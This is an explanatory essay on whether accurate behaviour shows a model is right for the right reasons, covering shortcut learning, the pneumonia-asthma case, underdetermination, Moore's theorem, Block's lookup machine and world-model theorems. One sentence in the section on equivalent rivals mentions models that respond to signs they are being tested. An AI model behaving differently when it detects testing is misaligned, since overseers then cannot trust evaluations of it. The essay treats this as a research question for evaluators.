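# Can accurate behaviour certify that a model is right for the right reasons?

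## What it means to be right for the right reasons

A machine-learning model is right for the right reasons when it reaches correct answers by a strategy its users would accept if they could see it. A model's *strategy* is the procedure inside it that turns an input into an output. The idea matters because nobody writes a trained model's strategy. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples, and any strategy that produces matching outputs will do. People who rely on the model usually see only its outputs, and perhaps how they change when the inputs change or when someone trains the model further. These observations are *behavioural evidence*, and philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about how much they can reveal about the model's strategy.

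A hospital study from the mid-1990s became the standard example. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount how researchers trained several kinds of model to predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.)

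The researchers also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the data, even though doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

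Testing on more patients from the same records could not expose the problem, because those patients had received the same care. A model without the asthma rule would, if anything, have scored slightly worse on them. The model was dangerous because a hospital relying on it as planned would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had made its prediction true.

The team never directly observed the neural networks using the rule that asthma lowers risk. They inferred that the networks had learned it because the rule-based system had. Someone could have checked by giving a network the same patient's record with and without asthma, and the researchers knew several ways to repair the fault. They still decided against the networks because these might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had looked for. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive care, a network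 might have recommended sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma rule, but whose weights people could read and correct. Their worry was justified. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer readable model to the records of 14,199 patients, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons, and the original study had missed both patterns.

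*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) defines the phrase in its title and proposes a way to train models away from bad reasons. Under its definition, a model is accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but it is right for the right reasons only if its implicit rules "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem".

A rule can meet one of those two conditions without meeting the other. It might hold up everywhere and still surprise experts, as a newly discovered symptom would, or it might match what experts believe and fail on new patients because the experts are wrong. The asthma rule doesn't clearly meet or fail either condition. It generalizes well to new patients if hospitals treat them as before, but breaks down once treatment depends on the prediction. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications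 Such As Health Care*, recalls that the doctors thought about the rule and decided it was probably a true pattern in the data. It fitted what they knew about hospitals but contradicted what they knew about asthma. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to specify the circumstances in which a rule must generalize and the expert knowledge it must fit.

### Having a good reason and relying on it

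Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, has an older version of this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines the *basing relation* as the relation between a reason and a belief held for that reason. Bondy and Carter point out in *Well-Founded Belief* that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones.

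The philosopher Keith Lehrer devised a hard case in 1971. A superstitious lawyer believes, from a reading of the cards, that his client did not commit the last of eight murders. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. He can see that the argument works, but he so badly wants one culprit for all eight murders that only the cards can make him believe the conclusion. Lehrer argued that the sound reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the cards alone determine what the lawyer believes.

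An image classifier can be in a position similar to the lawyer's. Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to one corner of each picture in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Every picture also showed the digit, so a good reason for the right answer was always available. The network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with 96% on a test without squares. It had evidently relied on the square for much of its training accuracy.

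Language models complicate this question because they also give reasons in words. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared language models' advice with the accompanying explanations on two tasks. For speeding up compiled programs, the advice worked 31 percentage points more often than the explanations were correct. In one case, the recommended change sped up a program, but the explanation wrongly attributed the gain to reduced memory delays. For choosing training settings for other models, the explanations were right 90% of the time, but the advice worked only 60% of the time. Two tasks cannot establish how common such mismatches are, but they do show that a model's account of its own reasons needs checking like any other output.

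### Two cues, four functions

A small example shows the limits of behavioural evidence. Suppose a model receives two yes/no cues, x1 and x2, and answers 0 or 1. The data contain only the inputs (0,0), with the correct answer 0, and (1,1), with the correct answer 1. Four different functions of x1 and x2 fit these data.

| Input (x1, x2) | First cue | Second cue | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), seen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
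| (0,1), unseen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0), unseen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1), seen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four score 100% on the data. This is *underdetermination by finite tests*, where several functions agree on every case tested but differ elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an everyday analogy. If someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, they did not buy six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

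If the intended rule was AND, a model that looks only at the first cue has learned a *shortcut*, a strategy based on a cue that goes with the right answer in the data but is not what makes it right. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formally defines a shortcut more narrowly, as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on all the training inputs and is shorter to write down. A learning method that favours short rules may then pick the shortcut. Training does have such biases. Ross and colleagues made small colour images that a network could sort equally well by checking whether the four corner pixels matched or whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Their network consistently learned the corner rule across restarts.

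More testing rules out more functions. In the two-cue case, also testing (0,1) and (1,0) leaves exactly one. But the number of possible inputs doubles with each added yes/no cue. Ten cues allow 1,024 inputs, and a model tested on 1,000 of them could still be computing any of 2^24 functions, or about 17 million.

Suppose someone tests all four inputs and the answer always equals the first cue, x1. The tests show which function the model computes, but not how it computes it. The model may copy x1, or it may compute x2 XOR (x1 XOR x2), where XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. This formula always gives x1 because x2 enters twice and cancels out. On (0,1), for example, the bracket is 1, and 1 XOR 1 is 0. This is an example of *underdetermination by complete behaviour*, in which several strategies compute the same function on every possible input.

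The difference could matter to a user who has forbidden the model to consult the second cue, perhaps because it records a patient's race. But no choice of input will reveal the difference, since changing x2 never changes the answer. Kevin McCain's account of basing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, distinguishes the two strategies. For McCain, a belief rests on a reason only if the reason is a direct cause of it, which means roughly that changing the reason would change the belief if everything else stayed fixed. Holding the value of the bracket fixed requires intervening inside the model, but once it is fixed, changing x2 flips the roundabout model's answer and not the copying model's. So only the roundabout model's answer rests partly on x2.

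*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a real pair of networks that behave alike but work differently inside. The first takes a pixel's coordinates and gives its colour, so its outputs together form a picture of a skull. Visitors to a website bred this network over many generations by picking images they liked. The researchers trained a second network by the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the connections to reduce error, until it drew effectively the same skull. The picture shows the output for every input, so it captures all of a network's behaviour. Inside, the bred network builds the skull from symmetrical parts, while the trained one patches it together and shows no left-right symmetry until its final layer.

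Philosophers distinguish underdetermination by the evidence so far from underdetermination by all possible evidence. The skulls are a case of the second kind only for someone who never looks inside. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends describing all the explanations that fit the evidence, then asking what further evidence would narrow the set.

### Grades of behavioural evidence

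The weakest behavioural evidence is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that usually resemble the training data. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without access to the X-rays. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), open models showed a similar pattern on medical image questions, scoring 62.63% with the image and 53.96% with the text alone. A benchmark score therefore doesn't show how much a model relied on the images. These results don't mean that models ignore the images they do receive, and the image usually improves the score.

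Accuracy under changed conditions is stronger evidence that a model is right for the right reasons than accuracy on ordinary test data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position, which happened to match the class. Ordinary test pictures cannot separate these rules. Testing on pictures with random sizes rules out pixel-counting, and the standard network had in fact learned position. However, a changed test rules out only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test for.

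Knowing the complete input-output function would remove that limitation, but nobody can obtain it for most models. Caruana and colleagues had 46 features for each pneumonia patient. Even if every feature were a yes or no, there would be 2^46 possible combinations, about 70 trillion.

Two models that give the same output for every input may still learn differently, so their behaviour after further training can reveal differences that the complete function does not. Suppose further training fixes the bracket in the two-cue example at 0. The roundabout model now answers with the second cue, but the copying model has no bracket, so this change cannot happen to it. Kumar and colleagues expect their skull networks to differ in a comparable way. When they altered single connections in the bred network, the skull changed in orderly ways, such as in the height of its mouth. Similar alterations to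 the trained network produced meaningless distortions, and the researchers argue that such disorder would hamper later learning. These alterations are only indirect evidence about learning, though, and inferring a model's strategy from what it learns next requires assumptions about how training changes it.

### What "certify" can mean

In the strictest sense, certifying a claim means proving it by ruling out every alternative. In the two-cue example, the model's outputs on the four inputs prove which function it computes, but they cannot prove that it copies x1 directly.

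A weaker certificate would establish only that the model is highly likely to be using one particular strategy. Copying x1 is far simpler than the roundabout calculation, so if training tends to find simple strategies, the model is probably copying. The strength of this conclusion depends on how well supported that assumption is.

Certifying a model can also mean approving it for a stated use. If the two-cue model will only receive the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), any of the four functions is adequate. Caruana makes the same point about pneumonia. An insurer forecasting costs under existing care does better with a model that includes the asthma effect, while a hospital deciding whom to admit needs a model without it.

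Lasting accuracy does not by itself justify acting on a model's predictions. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withholds treatment from the people it would help. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model ranks patients at least as well as before. The pneumonia model's error would have been easier to notice, because doctors would have seen supposedly low-risk asthmatics dying.

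### Five views

Sceptics hold that behaviour can never establish how a model works, because some other strategy would always produce the same outputs. Optimists think that sufficiently hard and varied tasks leave only one workable kind of strategy, so success on them is evidence that a model uses it. Defenders of inference to the best explanation accept that several strategies can fit the outputs, and choose among them as scientists choose among theories, by simplicity, scope and similar virtues. People who care only about reliability see no need to establish a model's strategy if it dependably gives good answers where it will be used. Some machine-learning researchers, including Ross and colleagues, would change training so that models are scored on their reasons as well as their answers.

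## The view that behaviour never settles how a model works

Sceptics argue that some other strategy could always have produced the same outputs. This argument is much older than machine learning. Philosophers of science developed it for theories about planets and light, and later writers adapted it to minds and machines.

### Testing hypotheses in groups

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued in the early twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics by itself. Any prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

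The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Duhem's example of Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air. The wave theory implied the reverse, and the result favoured the wave theory. Duhem replied that the experiment refuted the assumptions behind the particle theorists' prediction only as a set, and that physicists who cared enough about keeping the particle theory could have built a different optics to fit the result.

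In astronomy, this kind of rescue has both worked and failed. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same with Mercury and proposed a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's point to all knowledge. He argued that beliefs form a web that can be tested against experience only as a whole, and that people can keep any belief if they change enough of the others.

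Tests on trained models have this problem too, in a mild form. Suppose a tester gives a pneumonia network the same patient's record with and without asthma, and the predicted risk stays the same. The tester may conclude that the network ignores asthma, but that assumes nothing else in the record reveals it, such as a note about an inhaler. If the risk does change, the network may just be reacting oddly to a combination of entries that was absent from its training data. The tester can check these assumptions one at a time, though, because unlike an astronomer studying a planet, they can rerun the model from the same starting point on as many altered records as they like.

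### Rivals that make the same predictions

Duhem also pointed out that even if an experiment did eliminate the particle theory, it wouldn't prove the wave theory, because light might be something else altogether. Philosophers call this *contrastive* underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence supports more than one theory. The strongest version of the claim is that every theory has an *empirically equivalent* rival, which makes exactly the same predictions about everything observable. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example is Newton's mechanics, which gives the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity.

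Other philosophers offered recipes for making such rivals. One of André Kukla's takes any theory and produces the claim that everything observable is as the theory predicts, but the theory is false. Another says that the world obeys the theory while someone is observing and does something else the rest of the time. Kyle Stanford, the philosopher of science who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, thinks these are just versions of Descartes's evil demon, which threaten every belief equally and so reveal nothing special about science. He is also unimpressed by the drifting universe, because it is made by adding a claim for which, according to the theory itself, nobody could have evidence, and scientists can simply drop that claim. Like Philip Kitcher, who writes "Give us a rival explanation", most philosophers of science want to see a serious rival before they worry.

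Every computer program has rivals that behave identically, because a programmer can always add steps that cancel out. In the two-cue example, the formula x2 XOR (x1 XOR x2) uses x2 but always equals x1. So it is trivially true that every strategy has such rivals, though philosophers have never managed to prove the same of scientific theories in general. Stanford's advice to drop the surplus claim doesn't help here, because a user who has forbidden the model to consult x2 wants to know whether it does. However, the fact that a programmer can add these steps gives no reason to expect that training would produce the padded program. Only Kukla's world that changes when nobody is looking has a realistic counterpart, in models that respond to signs that someone is testing them.

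In 1991, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin published the best-known reply to the argument from equivalent rivals. They pointed out that people can observe more as instruments improve, and that the background assumptions behind a theory's predictions change, so two theories that nobody can tell apart today may make different predictions later. Defenders of underdetermination answer that the problem remains whenever a theory has some equivalent rival, even if the rival isn't always the same one.

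Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories can make the same predictions and still have different amounts of support. For example, one might follow from a more general theory that has done well elsewhere, so that some of the evidence for the general theory supports it too.

Both replies apply fairly well to trained models. Researchers already have the better instrument, since they can read a network's internal values. Two strategies that agree on every output can imply different internal values, which is how Kumar and colleagues could tell their two skull networks apart. A sceptic about behaviour can accept the first reply, because internal values aren't behavioural evidence. The second reply is a bigger problem for the sceptic, because what researchers learn about training from many other networks could make copying x1 far more credible than the roundabout formula, even though both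 fit this model's outputs perfectly.

### Rivals nobody has thought of

Stanford is a different kind of sceptic. He thinks the argument requires only that people repeatedly fail to think of very different theories that fit the evidence collected so far, and that these theories need not match on all possible evidence. John Stuart Mill had a similar worry in the nineteenth century, when he wrote of possible hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

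Stanford draws his evidence from the history of science. Mechanics, for example, went from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then Newton's, and then today's. At each stage, he argues, the available evidence also strongly supported the later theories, which nobody had yet imagined. He concludes that scientists have been in this position so often that they are probably in it now. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he concedes that history offers only fallible evidence for this, and other philosophers dispute the induction.

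This argument should worry people who test models more than any other from philosophy of science, because testers design their tests around the shortcuts that occur to them. The pneumonia researchers, for example, found the asthma rule and missed others like it. But an induction like Stanford's would need a record of how often testers have missed the strategy a model was really using, and one famous case provides little evidence of that.

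Unlike historians of physics, testers of models can also generate inputs at random, and a random input can expose a rival function that nobody has thought of. If there are few enough inputs to test them all, the tester excludes every rival function.

For larger models, a tester can use random sampling to put a likely upper limit on how often a rule nobody has thought of changes the answer. If the tester draws 3,000 records at random and the model always gives the answer the supposed rule predicts, the tester can be about 95% confident that the model departs from that rule on fewer than one in a thousand records drawn the same way. The model could still be following a different rule that gives different answers only on rarer records, or that always gives the same answers.

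### Moore's theorem

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine from its inputs and outputs alone. He considered *finite-state machines*, which are always in one of a limited number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to its next state, and the state determines the output.

In a classroom example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a box has a light and two buttons, labelled 0 and 1. An experimenter presses the buttons in various orders for an hour. Button 0 always turns the light off if it was on, button 1 always turns it on if it was off, and nothing else seems to happen. The obvious design has two states, on and off. Can the experimenter conclude that the box is built this way?

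Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results, though some further experiment would distinguish the two. A finite experiment therefore cannot establish which machine is being tested, even if the experimenter has several copies of it.

The light example shows why. Suppose the experimenter pressed the button once a second for an hour, or 3,600 times in all. A rival box could count the presses, behave normally through the 3,600th, and then leave the light on for ever. It would need a separate state for each combination of count and light, or about 7,200 states, which fit in thirteen bits of memory. A longer experiment would expose this box, but not one built to behave normally until that experiment ended.

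Moore showed, however, that a finite experiment can identify the machine if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states and the machine meets two conditions. Some sequence of inputs must lead from any state to any other, so that the experimenter can always reach every state. Any two states must also respond differently to some sequence of inputs, because otherwise no experiment could tell them apart.

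If the experimenter can also reset the machine, any two machines that behave differently and have at most n states each will differ on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs. Someone who knows that the light box has at most two states only needs to try the eight possible sequences of three presses, resetting the box each time. For ten states and two buttons, there are 2^19 sequences of 19 presses, or about 524,000.

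Restarting a trained model is easy, and the size of its memory limits the number of states, but that limit is usually enormous. A model that carried only 100 yes/no values from one step to the next could have 2^100 states, which is more than 10^30, and the test sequences would need about twice that many steps. Some models, such as simple image classifiers, avoid this problem because they keep nothing between pictures. They can't count the pictures they have seen, so the tester only has to worry about the number of possible pictures.

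Even a complete experiment wouldn't reveal everything about the box. A light box with two interchangeable "on" states, used in turn, would behave exactly like the simple box, but Moore's condition on states excludes it by assumption. The experiment therefore identifies the smallest machine with the observed behaviour, and the actual device may have more states.

### Pictures or sentences in the head

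In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether the mind stores mental images as something like pictures or as propositions, which are abstract statements about an object's parts and how they fit together. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data could never settle the dispute. Nobody can test a representation alone, because it produces no behaviour until some process uses it. If a theorist changes the representation, a suitable change in the process can keep the predicted behaviour the same.

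Anderson turned this into a proof. A theory, in his scheme, has a set of internal representations and three kinds of process. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into a representation. Transformation, T, turns one representation into another. Decoding, D, turns a representation into a response. A second theory has different representations and its own encoding, E*. Anderson showed that it can mimic the first theory if there is a mapping f from the first set of representations to the second that meets these conditions:

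- Different representations in the first theory always have different counterparts in the second.
- A computation can reverse the mapping, recovering the original representation from its counterpart.
- The two encodings match for every stimulus S, so that f⁻¹(E*(S)) = E(S).

Together these make up what Anderson calls the *preservation of internal distinctions*. The second theory can then use the transformation T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹. Read from right to left, T* converts the second theory's representation into the first theory's form, applies the original transformation T, and converts the result back. The second theory decodes with D* = D∘f⁻¹. The two theories now predict the same response to every stimulus.

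Anderson applied the proof to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer when the letter was further from upright, which suggested that they were turning a picture in their heads. In a picture theory, the letter can be represented as a grid of ones and zeros that is rotated in small steps. In a propositional theory, it can be represented without a grid, as a list of lines with their lengths and their angles to an axis, and the angles can change in equally small steps. Anderson thought that changing an angle slowly was no more arbitrary than rotating a picture slowly.

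His conditions do exclude some rivals. A representation that throws information away may be unable to mimic one that keeps it. For example, if the network that told stars from moons by their position recorded only position, it couldn't mimic a network that recorded shape, because a star and a moon can appear in the same place. Shortcuts often discard information like this, and the right test picture will expose them. The proof covers rivals that keep all the distinctions but organize them differently.

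Anderson's mimic also goes through the same sequence of steps as the original. He agrees with those who feel that the difference between two such theories is almost meaningless. This makes his result less alarming for someone checking a medical model, who wants to know whether the model relies on the disease or on the hospital's habits, and may not care whether it stores either one as a grid or a list. Other mimics might take different steps, but he doesn't construct any in this proof.

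In separate critiques published in 1979, Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that Anderson had made mimicry too easy by assuming whatever processes the rival theory needed. Response times are the clearest example. Under Anderson's general recipe, the rival carries out three operations where the original carries out one, so it should be slower. Pylyshyn wanted a psychological theory to reproduce the steps people go through as well as their answers, and he thought the pattern of response times across easier and harder tasks was evidence about those steps.

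Anderson anticipated this problem. He assumed that the rival's operations could be fast enough to keep up, and argued that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. He also showed how hard response times are to interpret. In one experiment, Cooper and Peter Podgorny asked people to recognize polygons with between 6 and 24 points, and found that complexity made no difference to recognition time. Although this seemed to favour picture-like matching of the whole shape at once, people could have remembered a smaller portion of the complicated polygons, because the wrong shapes they had to reject had more points out of place.

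Still, Anderson conceded that efficiency and simplicity might show whether the mind uses one code or two, though not what kind of code either one is. Suppose that complexity really does slow people down when they match words but not when they match pictures. A theory with only one code can fit this result, but only by supposing that the mind has a faster method and doesn't use it on words, which Anderson called "outrageously inefficient".

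The dispute would go differently for a trained network. Engineers know how fast the hardware runs, so nobody can simply assume that a rival strategy is quick enough. However, a standard image classifier does the same amount of arithmetic on every picture, so its response times contain almost no information about its strategy. The number of layers is more useful because it limits how many steps the network can take one after another. Researchers can use this limit to rule out strategies that need more steps, which nobody could do for Anderson's subjects.

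### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the most famous machine in this debate. He used it to argue against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Alan Turing's test looks for this capacity by having a judge converse by teletype with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

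Block imagines a team of programmers who list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. A judge types a sentence, and a machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine would converse sensibly for the whole hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the cleverness belongs to the programmers.

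A much simpler program would have been enough to show that people can misjudge a real conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s, which Block describes, picked out keywords and returned stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. But a defender of behavioural tests could answer that more probing questions would have exposed the program.

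Block rules out that reply by supposing that the machine matches a person in its potential behaviour as well as its actual behaviour. The machine has a sensible answer to everything the judge might have typed, so no other question within the hour would distinguish it from a person. It differs only in how it produces its answers.

Block also strengthens his opponents' position. Paralysed people and people pretending to be stupid can be intelligent without giving sensible replies, so intelligence can't simply be a tendency to give them. Block therefore lets his opponents define it as a capacity to reply sensibly, which these people still have and his machine has too. His argument also extends beyond a machine that only types. Any creature whose senses deliver a limited number of distinct signals can receive only a limited number of sequences of them in a given time, so in principle the programmers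 could list those as well and build a robot.

Block uses the example of a chess player named Jones to answer people who say he is just changing the meaning of "intelligent". Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second, and copies each one's moves against the other. His play is excellent, but anyone who learned how he did it would stop admiring his chess.

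In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin examined how researchers argue that a neural network works the way the brain does. They found that much of this reasoning commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Researchers assume that if a network works like the brain, it will behave as people do, and then conclude that it works like the brain because it does behave as people do. It would be the same mistake to conclude that Jones is a grandmaster because he behaves like one.

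The objection is correct that behaviour cannot logically prove how a model works. But scientists rarely have proof, and an observation that a hypothesis predicts can still make the hypothesis more likely. How much more likely depends on how well rival hypotheses predicted the same observation.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, argues that Block drew the wrong conclusion from his example. He agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If he is right, the example doesn't count against judging intelligence by behaviour. But we can ask what strategy a model uses without deciding whether it is intelligent. Looking up a stored reply and working one out are different strategies, and that difference is enough for Block's example to challenge behavioural evidence about how a model works.

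The size of the list is a more practical objection. Block himself roughly estimated that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, each with 10^15 meaningful possibilities. That gives 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, instead calculated the longest test that a machine of this kind could pass.

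He assumed that speech carries about 5 bits of information per word at 200 words a minute, or roughly 17 bits a second. Each extra second then multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. For his most generous estimates, he assumed the machine could store one bit in every Planck volume, a region about 10^−35 metres across. That storage would be vastly denser than any real memory.

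| Size and density of the store | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, one bit per Planck volume, ignoring the time signals take | 37 seconds |
| One bit per Planck volume, counting only storage that light can reach in time | 27 seconds |
| As large as the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 6 seconds |

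If the universe were ten times older and its radius ten times larger, the first figure would rise by only 0.6 seconds. So if something converses sensibly for five minutes on whatever the judge brings up, it isn't Block's machine. Shieber draws a conclusion about what is going on inside from behaviour, which the sceptic says nobody can do, though his argument also needs a premise from physics.

Block anticipated objections about size. He argued that his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, and that a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case a head-sized volume could hold the whole list. Shieber's figures rule out that possibility because they include a limit on how much a region can store.

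Another of Block's machines calculates the movements of every particle in a particular person's body, rather than using a list, and so types whatever that person would have typed. Block doubts that this machine would be intelligent either. Shieber's calculation doesn't apply to it, though it may be impossible to build for other reasons.

The same reasoning about size can rule out some strategies for a trained model. A full table for 46 yes/no features, with one bit for each answer, would take 2^46 bits, or nearly 9 terabytes. A network of a few megabytes can't be storing that table. But it could be storing a few common cases and handling the rest with crude rules, much as Block suggested combining a smaller list with Weizenbaum's tricks. Size doesn't rule out most shortcuts, because they need very little storage. The asthma rule, for example, takes one line.

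### How likely are the rivals?

In 1990, Laudan complained that people who appeal to underdetermination defend a weak claim and then draw conclusions from a strong one. They show that some rival hypothesis is always logically possible, then argue as if believing the rival would be just as reasonable. Moore's and Block's machines and Anderson's mimicking theories support only the weak claim.

Quine would have objected that the standards for what is reasonable are also part of the web of belief, so they can be revised like everything else in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes Laudan's reply less decisive than it looks. For trained models, the objection means that someone who expects a network to have found a simple strategy is relying on a belief about training, which could be wrong and which researchers can investigate.

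Probability theory makes the sceptic's point precise. When new evidence arrives, the odds between two hypotheses should change according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis ÷ its probability under the second)

Suppose that, before any tests, copying x1 is a thousand times as likely as computing x2 XOR (x1 XOR x2). Both strategies give the same output on all four inputs, so copying is still a thousand times as likely after all the tests. The sceptic is right that the tests don't distinguish the two strategies. But it doesn't follow that they are equally likely, or that nobody could have good grounds for the thousand-to-one odds. Those grounds might come from knowledge of how training works, from inspecting the network, or, as some philosophers think, from explanatory virtues such as simplicity, which act as tie-breakers.

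How seriously we should take the sceptic also depends on which rival explanation they have in mind. A light box with a hidden counter would be cheap to build, but a person who finds an ordinary light box has no reason to think that anyone built one. By contrast, anyone who knew how the training pictures for Ross and colleagues' digit classifier were made should have suspected, before running any tests, that it relied on the grey square, because a shade of grey is easier to read than handwriting.

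## The view that hard and varied tasks settle it

The digit classifier could rely on the grey square because the training pictures offered a shortcut to the right answer. Optimists think that harder and more varied tasks remove such shortcuts until only one kind of strategy works. Since 2025, researchers have proved several theorems of this kind.

### The good-regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a famous precursor to this idea in 1970, a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

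Conant and Ashby's proof supports much less than their paper's title suggests. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025, *General agents contain world models*). Conant and Ashby treated this fixed pairing as a model. But a regulator that takes one action in every state also has a fixed pairing, and nobody could use it to predict anything. Richens and colleagues wanted to show that a competent agent must contain enough information to predict the effects of its actions.

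### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

In the theorem, an *agent* is a system that takes a goal and chooses actions to reach it. Its environment has a limited number of states. In each state the agent picks one of at least two actions, and the environment moves to a new state with a fixed probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random. A *world model* is an estimate of all the probabilities of moving between states, with a limit on its error.

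A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal can also include alternatives, so a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent at every goal up to some depth, meaning that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's chance, where δ is its *failure rate*. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

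Goals with alternatives let an experimenter ask the agent either-or questions. Suppose the experimenter wants to know P, the probability that a certain action in a certain state has a certain outcome. The agent has to try the action ten times, and its first move commits it to betting that the outcome will occur either at most k times or more than k times. If P is 0.3, the chances of winning are as follows.

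| k | "At most k" wins | "More than k" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

An experimenter who doesn't know P can estimate it by raising k from 0 to 10 and watching for the agent to switch to "at most k". The best agent switches when k reaches 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it could take either bet when k is 2 or 3, because the worse bet still has more than half the better one's chance of winning. The estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More tries make the goal deeper and the estimate more precise.

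The main theorem limits the error of an estimate P̂ that an experimenter gets in this way from any agent that is competent enough:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ)))

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, for goals of depth 11, and at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.07, for goals of depth 101. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 must contain an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. At depth 10,001, its error is at most about 0.02.

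The guarantee is weaker for rare outcomes. If P is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the limit at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is more than P. The theorem is therefore consistent with an agent that treats a one-in-a-hundred disaster as impossible.

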